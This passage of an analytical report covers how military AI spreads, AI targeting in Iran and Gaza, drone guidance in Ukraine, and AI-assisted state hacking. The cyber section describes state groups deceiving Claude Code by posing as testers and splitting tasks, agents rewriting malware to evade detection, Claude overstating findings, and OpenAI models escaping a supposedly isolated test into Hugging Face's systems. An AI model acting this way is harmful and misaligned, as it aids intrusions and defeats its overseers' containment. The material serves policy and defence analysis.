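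The Americans were slower to do this than that summary suggests. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) describes a 1929 exercise in which the carrier Saratoga surprised the defenders of the Panama Canal, and another in 1932 in which the Lexington staged a mock air attack on Pearl Harbor. The official reports focused on operational faults, and the navy kept planning around battleships. In the Guadalcanal campaign of 1942, its carriers fought alone or in loose pairs, without standard formations or a reliable way to direct their fighters, and the navy lost the Wasp and the Hornet. Officers then circulated studies of what had gone wrong and wrote a common doctrine, so that commanders could regroup carriers without retraining the crews. By early 1944 the navy's carriers could keep up attacks across the Central Pacific. Japan had begun the war with better carrier aircraft and more experienced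 pilots, but it could not train replacements fast enough.

Few states have adopted carrier warfare since. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. China had been working on carrier operations for two decades when Horowitz wrote in 2018 that it was "only just starting to build real competency". The difficulty of organising carrier warfare delayed China without stopping it, and the Lowy Institute's *A red banner year for the PLA* pictures a stealth fighter preparing to take off from its newest carrier, the Fujian. Most other countries chose submarines and anti-ship missiles, which threaten carriers at much lower cost. States may respond to AI similarly, by looking for a cheap way to defeat a rival's system instead of copying it.

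Horowitz's theory gives a mixed forecast for the spread of military AI. Training an advanced model takes expensive hardware, but the finished model is software, which he expects to spread more easily, especially where civilian companies want it too. How much a military must change to adopt AI depends on the use. Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to search drone video, speeds up an existing job without threatening anyone's career, whereas replacing crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would threaten many careers and so meet resistance. Horowitz sees such resistance in the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), he said that the Pentagon had been slow to expand even the uses of AI that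 had proved effective.

Today's leading powers may still fall behind. When HMS Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete in 1906, Germany gained on Britain partly because it had no large, outdated fleet to replace. A young force with few established careers to protect could likewise adopt AI sooner than the U.S. military.

### Why advanced weapons became harder to copy

Horowitz mainly studies how forces use a technology, while Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, then researchers at the NATO Defense College and ETH Zurich, study how states build it. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they challenge the belief that latecomers can catch up cheaply by copying the leader. Imperial Germany quickly built battleships comparable to the Dreadnought, but China was still struggling to match the American F-22 stealth fighter when they wrote, even though foreign investment, trade and large-scale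 spying should have helped.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli gave two reasons why advanced military technology is hard to copy in an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority*. A copier now needs a far more advanced industrial and scientific base than imitators once did. Much of the know-how is also tacit, learned through practice rather than written down, and is spread among a great many specialists. Stolen designs may leave out how to produce a material or make the parts work together, and tiny errors, such as a variation in the width of an engine's cooling holes, can be catastrophic. Mauro Gilli said that China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion in the previous decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

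Software adds to the difficulty. In *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (2018), Gilli and Gilli give the example of 5.9 defects per thousand lines of code. A modern fighter runs on millions of lines, and at that rate each million would contain 5,900 defects. They add that a network performs only as well as its weakest part, so an excellent drone adds little if its data links and ground crews are poor.

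This argument applies to AI only in part, because a copied model, unlike a stolen blueprint, is already a finished product. The difficult part is fitting the model to a particular sensor, testing it in bad weather and updating it when the enemy changes its camouflage. In *Imitation, innovation, disruption* (2019), Gilli and Gilli thought AI would not give weaker states an easy way around these problems, especially for ships and aircraft that have to survive against a capable opponent.

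Robert Farley, an expert on military technology, questioned Gilli and Gilli's central comparison between the Dreadnought and modern stealth aircraft. He argued that the Dreadnought rearranged existing technologies, while stealth required new research. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli replied that the ship relied on new turbines and fire-control equipment, and that the F-22 improved on earlier stealth aircraft. Farley also pointed out, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), that they said little about the arms trade. A state that cannot copy a weapon may be able to buy one with the AI already installed.

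China has also advanced since 2019. *China's Military Is Now Leading* (Roggeveen, 2026) describes its move from imitator to leader in several fields. A US Air Force researcher quoted in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) is less impressed by China's understanding of how the United States uses stealth, but acknowledges that China is rapidly fielding stealth aircraft of its own. The 2019 article is still good evidence that copying complex weapons takes decades, but it gives little reason to think that a rich and determined state will fail to do it.

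Their judgement on drones has proved less accurate. Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", and that most countries lacked the communications and other support that drones needed. Both sides in Ukraine have since made cheap drones a central weapon. The argument about complexity applies much better to aircraft with advanced jet engines than to small drones built from civilian parts.

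### Skills across a whole economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, looks at a longer period in his book (reviewed in Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*) on general-purpose technologies, which have uses in many industries. He argues that a country rises more by using such a technology throughout its economy than by leading the few industries that produce it.

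Ding's example from computing is Japan, which led in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s. The United States had more software engineers and computer scientists, and it brought computers into more of its workplaces. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* explains that Ding calls this broad base of trained people "skill infrastructure" and thinks its absence kept Japan from overtaking the United States. He judged the United States better placed than China to develop such a base for AI, according to a discussion of his book in *Asia Policy* (2025).

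If Ding is right, keeping the newest model from a rival matters less than how many of the rival's engineers can use last year's model. His theory, however, is about economic growth over decades. Growth eventually pays for armed forces, but a country could lose a war long before then. Civilian skills also do not automatically reach the military. Horowitz notes that companies pay AI engineers more than armed forces can, so the military may have to buy its AI from those companies.

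### Resilience in place of denial

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, and Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, argue that attempts to keep models from others will not last, so governments should focus on resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Resilience measures work whichever model the attacker has. A power company might keep manual controls in case intruders disable its computers, and an army might spread its ammunition over more depots so that a better targeting system finds less in each.

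People who want to slow the spread also value time for defence. The two sides disagree about whether to spend money and political effort on lengthening the delay or on using it to build defences. A government can do some of both, but restrictions also hurt defenders, because a hospital or a small ally that cannot obtain a model cannot use it to find flaws in its own systems. Pruet and colleagues say the importance of resilience will depend on how far AI reduces the resources needed for cyber, chemical and biological attacks, which they list as an open question.

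Resilience also requires organisations to absorb new technology, which is a difficulty for this view. If armies are slow to reorganise around a new technology, water companies and ministries probably are as well. A small group of hackers with no procurement rules may start using a new model long before the utility it attacks has approved a purchase. Resilience works best against damage that a society can repair, so it offers much less protection against a nuclear strike.

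### Where little organisation is needed

Cheap drones and hacking are the hardest cases for the view, because a few people with ordinary equipment can do harm with either. Horowitz's theory accounts for these cases, as it predicts that an innovation will spread quickly if it needs little money and little reorganisation. But they do mean that the slogan "software spreads faster than power" does not apply to every use of AI.

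*Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose models have made military AI easier for smaller states to adopt, because these states can license a model instead of building one. It also warns that open models will help terrorists and militias do more damage. But organisation matters more as the scale grows. A militia that can launch ten drones is far less capable than an army that replaces thousands every month and rewrites their software whenever the enemy changes its jamming.

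AI may also supply some of the missing skills. Models write code, so a force may need fewer programmers to connect them to its equipment. They can also help with planning and teach new staff. Mishra and colleagues say that AI could reduce the number of analysts needed to prepare a wargame, and report that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations. To the extent that this works, a state that copies a model also gets some of the skills needed to use it.

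AI can replace some human skills more easily than others. A hacking attempt on a computer often succeeds or fails within seconds, so a model can test its work and try again. But crews learn to launch and recover aircraft on a crowded deck by practising together, and no model can do that practice for them. Lonergan cites Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who expect AI to help armed forces most with organisation, planning and logistics, but not to replace human judgement in battle.

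Poorly trained staff may also trust AI too much. Horowitz describes research with Lauren Kahn in which people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little trusted it more than its accuracy justified, and people who knew more judged it more accurately. A force that used AI to make up for a lack of training could end up staffed largely by the overconfident middle group. Better models make this overconfidence harder to correct, because users rarely see them fail.

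### Evidence for and against

Horowitz concedes that explanations based on military culture risk circularity, since it is hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt a technology until it has tried. Absorption has the same problem, because no result could count against the theory if every force that gains little from AI is assumed to have lacked absorption. A force may also ignore a technology because it has no use for it. *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (Gilli and Gilli, 2015) defends an article on suicide bombing that considered such tactical incentives alongside adoption capacity.

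A fair test therefore needs predictions made in advance, about forces that want the technology and have obtained it.

| Kind of force | Would support the view | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Armies with the same software and similar drones get very different results for years, and the better-trained ones do best | A poorly trained army obtains the software and matches experienced units within months |
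| Cyber | After a capable open-weight model appears, the most damaging intrusions still come from states with established hacking units | Groups with no record of serious hacking soon carry out attacks that used to take a specialist team |
| Nuclear | States with the same image-sorting software differ widely in how well they track mobile launchers, because few have enough satellites and analysts | A state with few sensors of its own tracks a rival's launchers reliably, using a copied model and commercial images |

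Wars and intrusions can build up evidence on conventional and cyber forces, but evidence on nuclear forces will be much harder to get, because a state that can find its rival's launchers has a strong reason to hide it. If the rival starts moving its launchers more often, outsiders learn that it fears detection, but not whether the launchers can be found.

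## How much AI adds to conventional forces

Recent wars provide some evidence of what AI adds to conventional forces. The United States used AI to plan strikes on Iran in the war that began on 28 February 2026, and Israel used it to pick targets in Gaza. In Ukraine, both sides fly drones that can steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts off the pilot.

### From sensor to strike

Before a force can strike a target, people have to find it, identify it, decide whether to attack it and choose a weapon. The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, lets them do most of this work on one screen. It grew out of Project Maven, the programme for searching drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, explains how it works.

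AI-assisted targeting starts with data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 sources to its system by 2024. A vision model searches the images and marks each possible target with a yellow box. Models of this kind usually give each detection a score, and operators see only those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real targets but produces more false alarms.

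Maven then places detections from different sensors on a shared map, a step known as fusion. An analyst can see, for example, whether a vehicle in a satellite image is parked where someone has been transmitting by radio. A language model (Anthropic's Claude at the start of the Iran war) summarises documents and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can also have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance.

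Once an officer picks a target, the software compares the available aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer chooses one, orders the attack from the same screen and watches the result through drones or satellites. American doctrine leaves the decision to strike with a commander. As the steps around that decision get faster, human review takes up a larger share of the total time, which puts it under more pressure.

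### Time, staff and accuracy

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. On those figures, the same people could analyse about 33 times as much if software did all the gathering, but slightly less than twice as much if it did half.

The best-documented saving in staff comes from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. The exercises used practice targets, which are easier to find than an enemy who is trying to hide. Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would give each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision if they shared the decisions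 equally.

Another army could not get the same results just by copying the software. Probasco calls the project "perhaps more of an organizational feat than a technical one". At least 21 companies took part, and developers revised the system in 90-day cycles that matched the exercises. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it. A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), so the Pentagon has had many people to train.

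Many of the figures from the Iran war come from officials who want the system to succeed. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* collects several of their claims. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports older test results.

| Figure | Who gave it | Reported by | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | The White House | Klare | Counts every target, however US forces found it |
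| More than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours | The Washington Post | Air Force Times | Probably includes many targets listed before the war |
| Hours or days of work cut to seconds | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of CENTCOM | The Washington Institute | A commander's summary, not a test result |
| Threat warnings reach cockpits in 2 to 3 seconds, down from 20 to 30 minutes | Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command | The Washington Institute | Concerns the safety of aircrews, not the search for targets |
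| 60 per cent accuracy in identifying objects, against 84 per cent for human analysts | Pentagon data, in a 2024 Bloomberg report | Air Force Times | Predates the war; under 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather |

The strike totals average one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about 340 a day over the whole period. They depend on the number of aircraft, missiles and crews as well as the software. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) explains that the United States had compiled its list of fixed targets over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving ones. The first-day total is therefore better evidence that Maven helped staff assign weapons quickly than that it found a thousand new targets.

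Software can find more objects in satellite imagery than analysts can, even if it is less accurate, because it can search images they don't have time to open. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. If analysts can look at 1 per cent of the images and identify 84 per cent of the objects in them, they will find less than 1 per cent of all the objects. A model that searches every image and identifies 60 per cent of the objects will find far more, although people will have to weed out its false alarms.

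Checking a model's detections is harder when its confidence scores are unreliable. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force model was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90 per cent. An officer who checked only the low-scoring detections would have missed most of the mistakes. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data.

### Gospel and Lavender

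The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two tools in Gaza whose role is much more disputed. Gospel recommends buildings and other sites to attack, while Lavender deals with people. Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said the military had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. The software probably does not explain the whole increase, because a military also collects more intelligence and assigns more staff during a war.

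Press accounts of Lavender rest mainly on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. The officers said the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics each person matched, and the list of possible targets reportedly reached 37,000 people at one point (Fortune, 2024). One officer, whom Longreads (2024) quotes from the magazine's report, spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the target was male. The officers knew that the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

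If a tenth of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list included about 3,700 people by mistake. One officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours at 20 seconds a name, but would need more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes a name. A long list therefore puts officers under strong pressure to keep each check short. Confirming that a target is male also doesn't reveal whether the software listed him by mistake.

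An accuracy figure means little unless it is clear what it counts, and "10 per cent" could refer to errors among everyone the software scored or only among the people it listed. Suppose that software scored a million adults, 30,000 of them militants, and classified 90 per cent of each group correctly. It would flag 27,000 militants and 97,000 civilians, so nearly four in five people on the list would be civilians. The reported list was much shorter, which suggests that the officers meant a tenth of the people listed.

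The IDF rejects the officers' account. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using AI to identify terrorists. An Israeli spokesman said that every target needs approval from an intelligence officer and a field commander, according to GPS Daily's *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets*. The approval requirement does not show how thorough the reviews were, because both officers could have spent only seconds on each target.

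Senior IDF officers debated the quality of intelligence from AI and whether its recommendations got enough scrutiny, according to The Jerusalem Post, citing The Washington Post. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, found no indication that the IDF had a process for correcting the model while it was in use. Without such a process, officers could keep receiving the same kind of wrong recommendation.

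### Whether faster targeting produces more mistakes

A force can make fewer mistakes per strike and still make more of them in total, because the total depends on two numbers:

expected mistakes = targets struck × share of targets that are wrong

A force that strikes 100 targets with an error rate of 2 per cent should expect two mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but lets the force strike 1,000 targets, the force should expect ten. It should expect even more if the faster pace leaves less time for review and the error rate rises.

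The most closely studied mistake of the Iran war happened on its first day, when a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars, a group that documents civilian casualties, reports in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* that it identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. A preliminary American assessment found the United States responsible, but the Pentagon had not released its full investigation by late November.

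Most of the evidence points to old data as the cause of the strike. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, because comparing old and new satellite images would have revealed new walls and a separate entrance. Crootof (2026) notes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that American forces also made deadly targeting mistakes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021.

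Speed may still have contributed. Staff clearing 1,000 targets for one day have less time to question an old entry than staff clearing 100. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In February the Pentagon had also cut CENTCOM's civilian casualty team from ten people to one, Air Force Times reports, citing Politico. That left fewer people to look for this kind of error as the Pentagon prepared to strike faster.

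Longer-term evidence comes from Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) finds that civilian harm from American strikes increased afterwards. This does not establish that Maven was the cause, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, and outsiders do not know which strikes used the software.

Shabibi also describes a case in which Maven was more directly linked to an attack. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was right, people misjudged who was inside, but a test of vehicle detection would still count the case as a success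 because the software correctly found a vehicle.

Software could also help protect civilians. Mishra and colleagues describe systems that pause an attack when they detect passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites. But in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, says that militaries rarely ask for such features. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because the force then can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

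### Drones that finish an attack without a pilot

In Ukraine, AI also does a much narrower job. Many of the small attack drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal with noise on the same frequencies. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so a jammer near the target has a great advantage. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone, the jammer is 100 metres from it, and both transmit at equal power in the open, the jammer's signal is stronger at the drone by a factor of:

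(10,000 metres ÷ 100 metres)² = 10,000

A drone's radio link to its pilot tends to fail in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot most needs it. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects the target while the picture is still clear. Software then tracks the target from one video frame to the next and keeps the drone heading towards it. The drone needs no more commands, so blocking the link at that point does not stop the attack. Jamming earlier in the flight can still work, because the pilot has to fly the drone close enough to see the target.

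The best-known hit rates are estimates and forecasts by people who follow or support the technology. Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, told Reuters in 2024 that most FPV drone units hit their targets 30–50 per cent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 per cent. Makarchuk predicted a hit rate of about 80 per cent with AI. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated that autonomous guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Measuring the effect properly would require giving similar crews drones with and without autonomous guidance, under the same jamming, and counting every launch.

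Finding a target is harder for software than following one a pilot has chosen. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives, where targets are in the open. His company still has an operator make the final decision to strike.

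Russian forces have responded partly by camouflaging vehicles, fitting them with metal cages and hanging nets over supply roads. The cages and nets can stop even a well-aimed drone. Russian forces have also built their own self-steering drones, including the Molniya that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Some of these drones use civilian chips.

Another Russian response needs no AI. Since 2024 Russian units have used large numbers of FPV drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, so the pilot can steer until impact. Ukraine has adopted the idea too, although the spool adds weight and the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Because the cable provides some of the benefit of AI terminal guidance, comparing that guidance only with ordinary radio-controlled drones exaggerates its value.

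### What the software costs and what it leaves to others

Terminal guidance can be worth buying even if the published hit rates are too optimistic. Suppose that an FPV drone costs $500, that guidance adds $100, and that the hit rate rises from 20 to 70 per cent:

- **Without guidance:** $500 ÷ 0.20 = $2,500 per hit
- **With guidance:** $600 ÷ 0.70 = about $860 per hit

At these prices, guidance would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate from 20 to 24 per cent. But a hit does not always destroy the target, and an army may run short of explosives or trained pilots before money.

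Maven costs far more, but so do the weapons it helps to direct. Palantir's contract is worth $1.3 billion. Dividing that by the 13,000 targets in Iran gives $100,000 per target, though the contract also pays for much other work. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $2 million, but the kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one costs only tens of thousands of dollars. Software is therefore not always the cheapest part of a strike, at least before adding the cost of the aircraft.

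In both uses, the software takes over tasks from people, such as watching video, copying coordinates between systems and steering in the last seconds. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. The military still needs satellites, bases and aircraft, and each strike still uses up a missile. A Ukrainian drone unit likewise still needs airframes, explosives, batteries, a working radio link for most of the flight and a crew that knows where to look.

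### Whether speed changes the outcome

AI clearly sped up the American campaign in Iran, but whether it changed the result is much less clear. The Washington Institute reports Cooper's claim that the United States met its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. Nearly nine months into the war, however, O'Connor reported that Iran was still striking American forces and that few oil tankers were risking passage through the Strait of Hormuz. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

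The war is a poor test of what AI would do in a contest between equals. The United States had such an advantage in aircraft and missiles that it could probably have hit most of the same fixed targets without Maven, only more slowly. Speed matters much more against targets that move. If a missile launcher stays in one place for 20 minutes, a force that needs an hour to find and strike it will be too late, but one that needs five minutes has a chance. Speed matters for the same reason in conventional strikes on nuclear launchers.

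In Ukraine, cheap drones have made it dangerous for either side to move vehicles near the front. Most of that change came from the number of drones and the skill of their pilots, before self-steering drones were common. Terminal guidance, which steers a drone during the last part of its flight, helps it keep hitting targets as jamming improves. Both sides have it, so neither can count on a lasting advantage.

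Terminal guidance and Maven also spread differently. Both armies in Ukraine obtained terminal guidance within a few years, which supports the view that nobody can contain such software. Maven fits the view that power spreads more slowly than software, because much of the system's value comes from the sensors, weapons and trained staff that the Pentagon has connected to it.

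## How much AI adds to cyber forces, and how soon others get it

A hacking unit needs far less hardware than Maven does, so a newcomer that gets the software is closer to having the capability. The best evidence of how states use AI for hacking comes from the companies that host the models, because they can see what customers ask the models to do.

### What state operators have done

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that intruders were using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

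People picked the targets. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split each intrusion into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude mapped the networks, searched for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. It needed a person's approval to launch an attack, use the passwords or take data out. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

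Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. If people had only the other 10 to 20 per cent to do, the same staff could in theory run five to ten times as many intrusions. In practice, the gain was smaller because Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. The estimate also measures effort rather than success, and it comes from the company that sells the model. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, independent analysts thought that the tools were unsophisticated, but that the way the group coordinated them and the amount it attempted were new.

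Others were soon working the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group with apparent links to Russian state espionage that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, and rewrote the malware until they no longer could. Defenders normally slow intruders down by learning to recognise their tools, which forces the intruders to build new ones, but automation makes rebuilding them much easier.

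The same group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. A cyber operation using AI thus obtained the kind of software that guides weapons in conventional war.

Anthropic also found criminals and a lone activist running campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is evidence that attackers outside established hacking units can turn AI into real capability. However, Anthropic selected its most notable cases, and it sees only what people do with its own models. It found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the attackers in these cases used weaker ones.

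### What frontier models could do in 2026

Researchers test AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with flaws for the models to find. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack, at about £65 an attempt. The best public models of eighteen months earlier had made almost no progress.

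The next month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by May, a newer version had completed it in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, the kind of computer network that runs a factory or power station.

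AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it.

Tests on real products suggest progress has been less complete. The security company Irregular had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success on 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

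Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the evidence and mentions one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests without causing the same alarm. The similar results cast doubt on Anthropic's lead, but they also mean that two companies had reached roughly the same level by April, so secrecy at one of them could not hold the ability back.

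In July, several OpenAI models found an unknown flaw and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. Unlike the simulated networks, Hugging Face is a working company with staff who could respond.

### The test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due for release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests.

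The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. A model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for every stage it reaches. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

The second test, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack across about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The average ExploitBench score for the leading American models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

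| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% | 24% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 20 on average | 0 |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest | Not reported |

Kimi K3 needs about ten attempts for each complete network attack, while a model that succeeds 65 per cent of the time needs about one and a half. Someone attacking many weakly defended companies could make up much of that difference by paying for more attempts. More attempts may not help with developing exploits, because Kimi K3 never reached full code execution on ExploitBench. It scored 32 per cent because the benchmark gives credit for earlier stages, but an attacker may gain little from an exploit that stops halfway.

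Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would have about a 15 per cent chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts. The Last Ones is easier than a real target, because nobody defends the network, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the designers planted a route for the attacker. The result supports only the claim that anyone with the weights and enough computers could have Kimi K3 attack a small, poorly defended network with some chance of success.

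### How long others have to wait

Researchers measure how far an open model lags by finding an older closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, 2026) made this comparison using AISI's simulated networks and 70 separate tasks, which ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need ten years' experience. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI (2026) separately matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of the same closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier.

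Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines several benchmarks into one index. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) used it in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* to compare GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model, with closed models. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162), while the leading closed models had reached 171, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

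The newest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, which used three new ranges with stronger defences. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that, on one of these ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. Neither model solved Zero Energy.

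| Measured by | Open-weight model | Closed models with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, combined index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (March and April 2026) | 6–7 months |
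| AISI, newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months, or 5 to the release of the weights |

These lags are somewhat longer than the lag in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. The Decoder suggests a possible reason for the difference in Kimi K3's case. If Moonshot trained the model largely on Claude's answers, the model would have learned little about advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks such requests. Even if that is right, the obstacle did not last, since Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5 within months.

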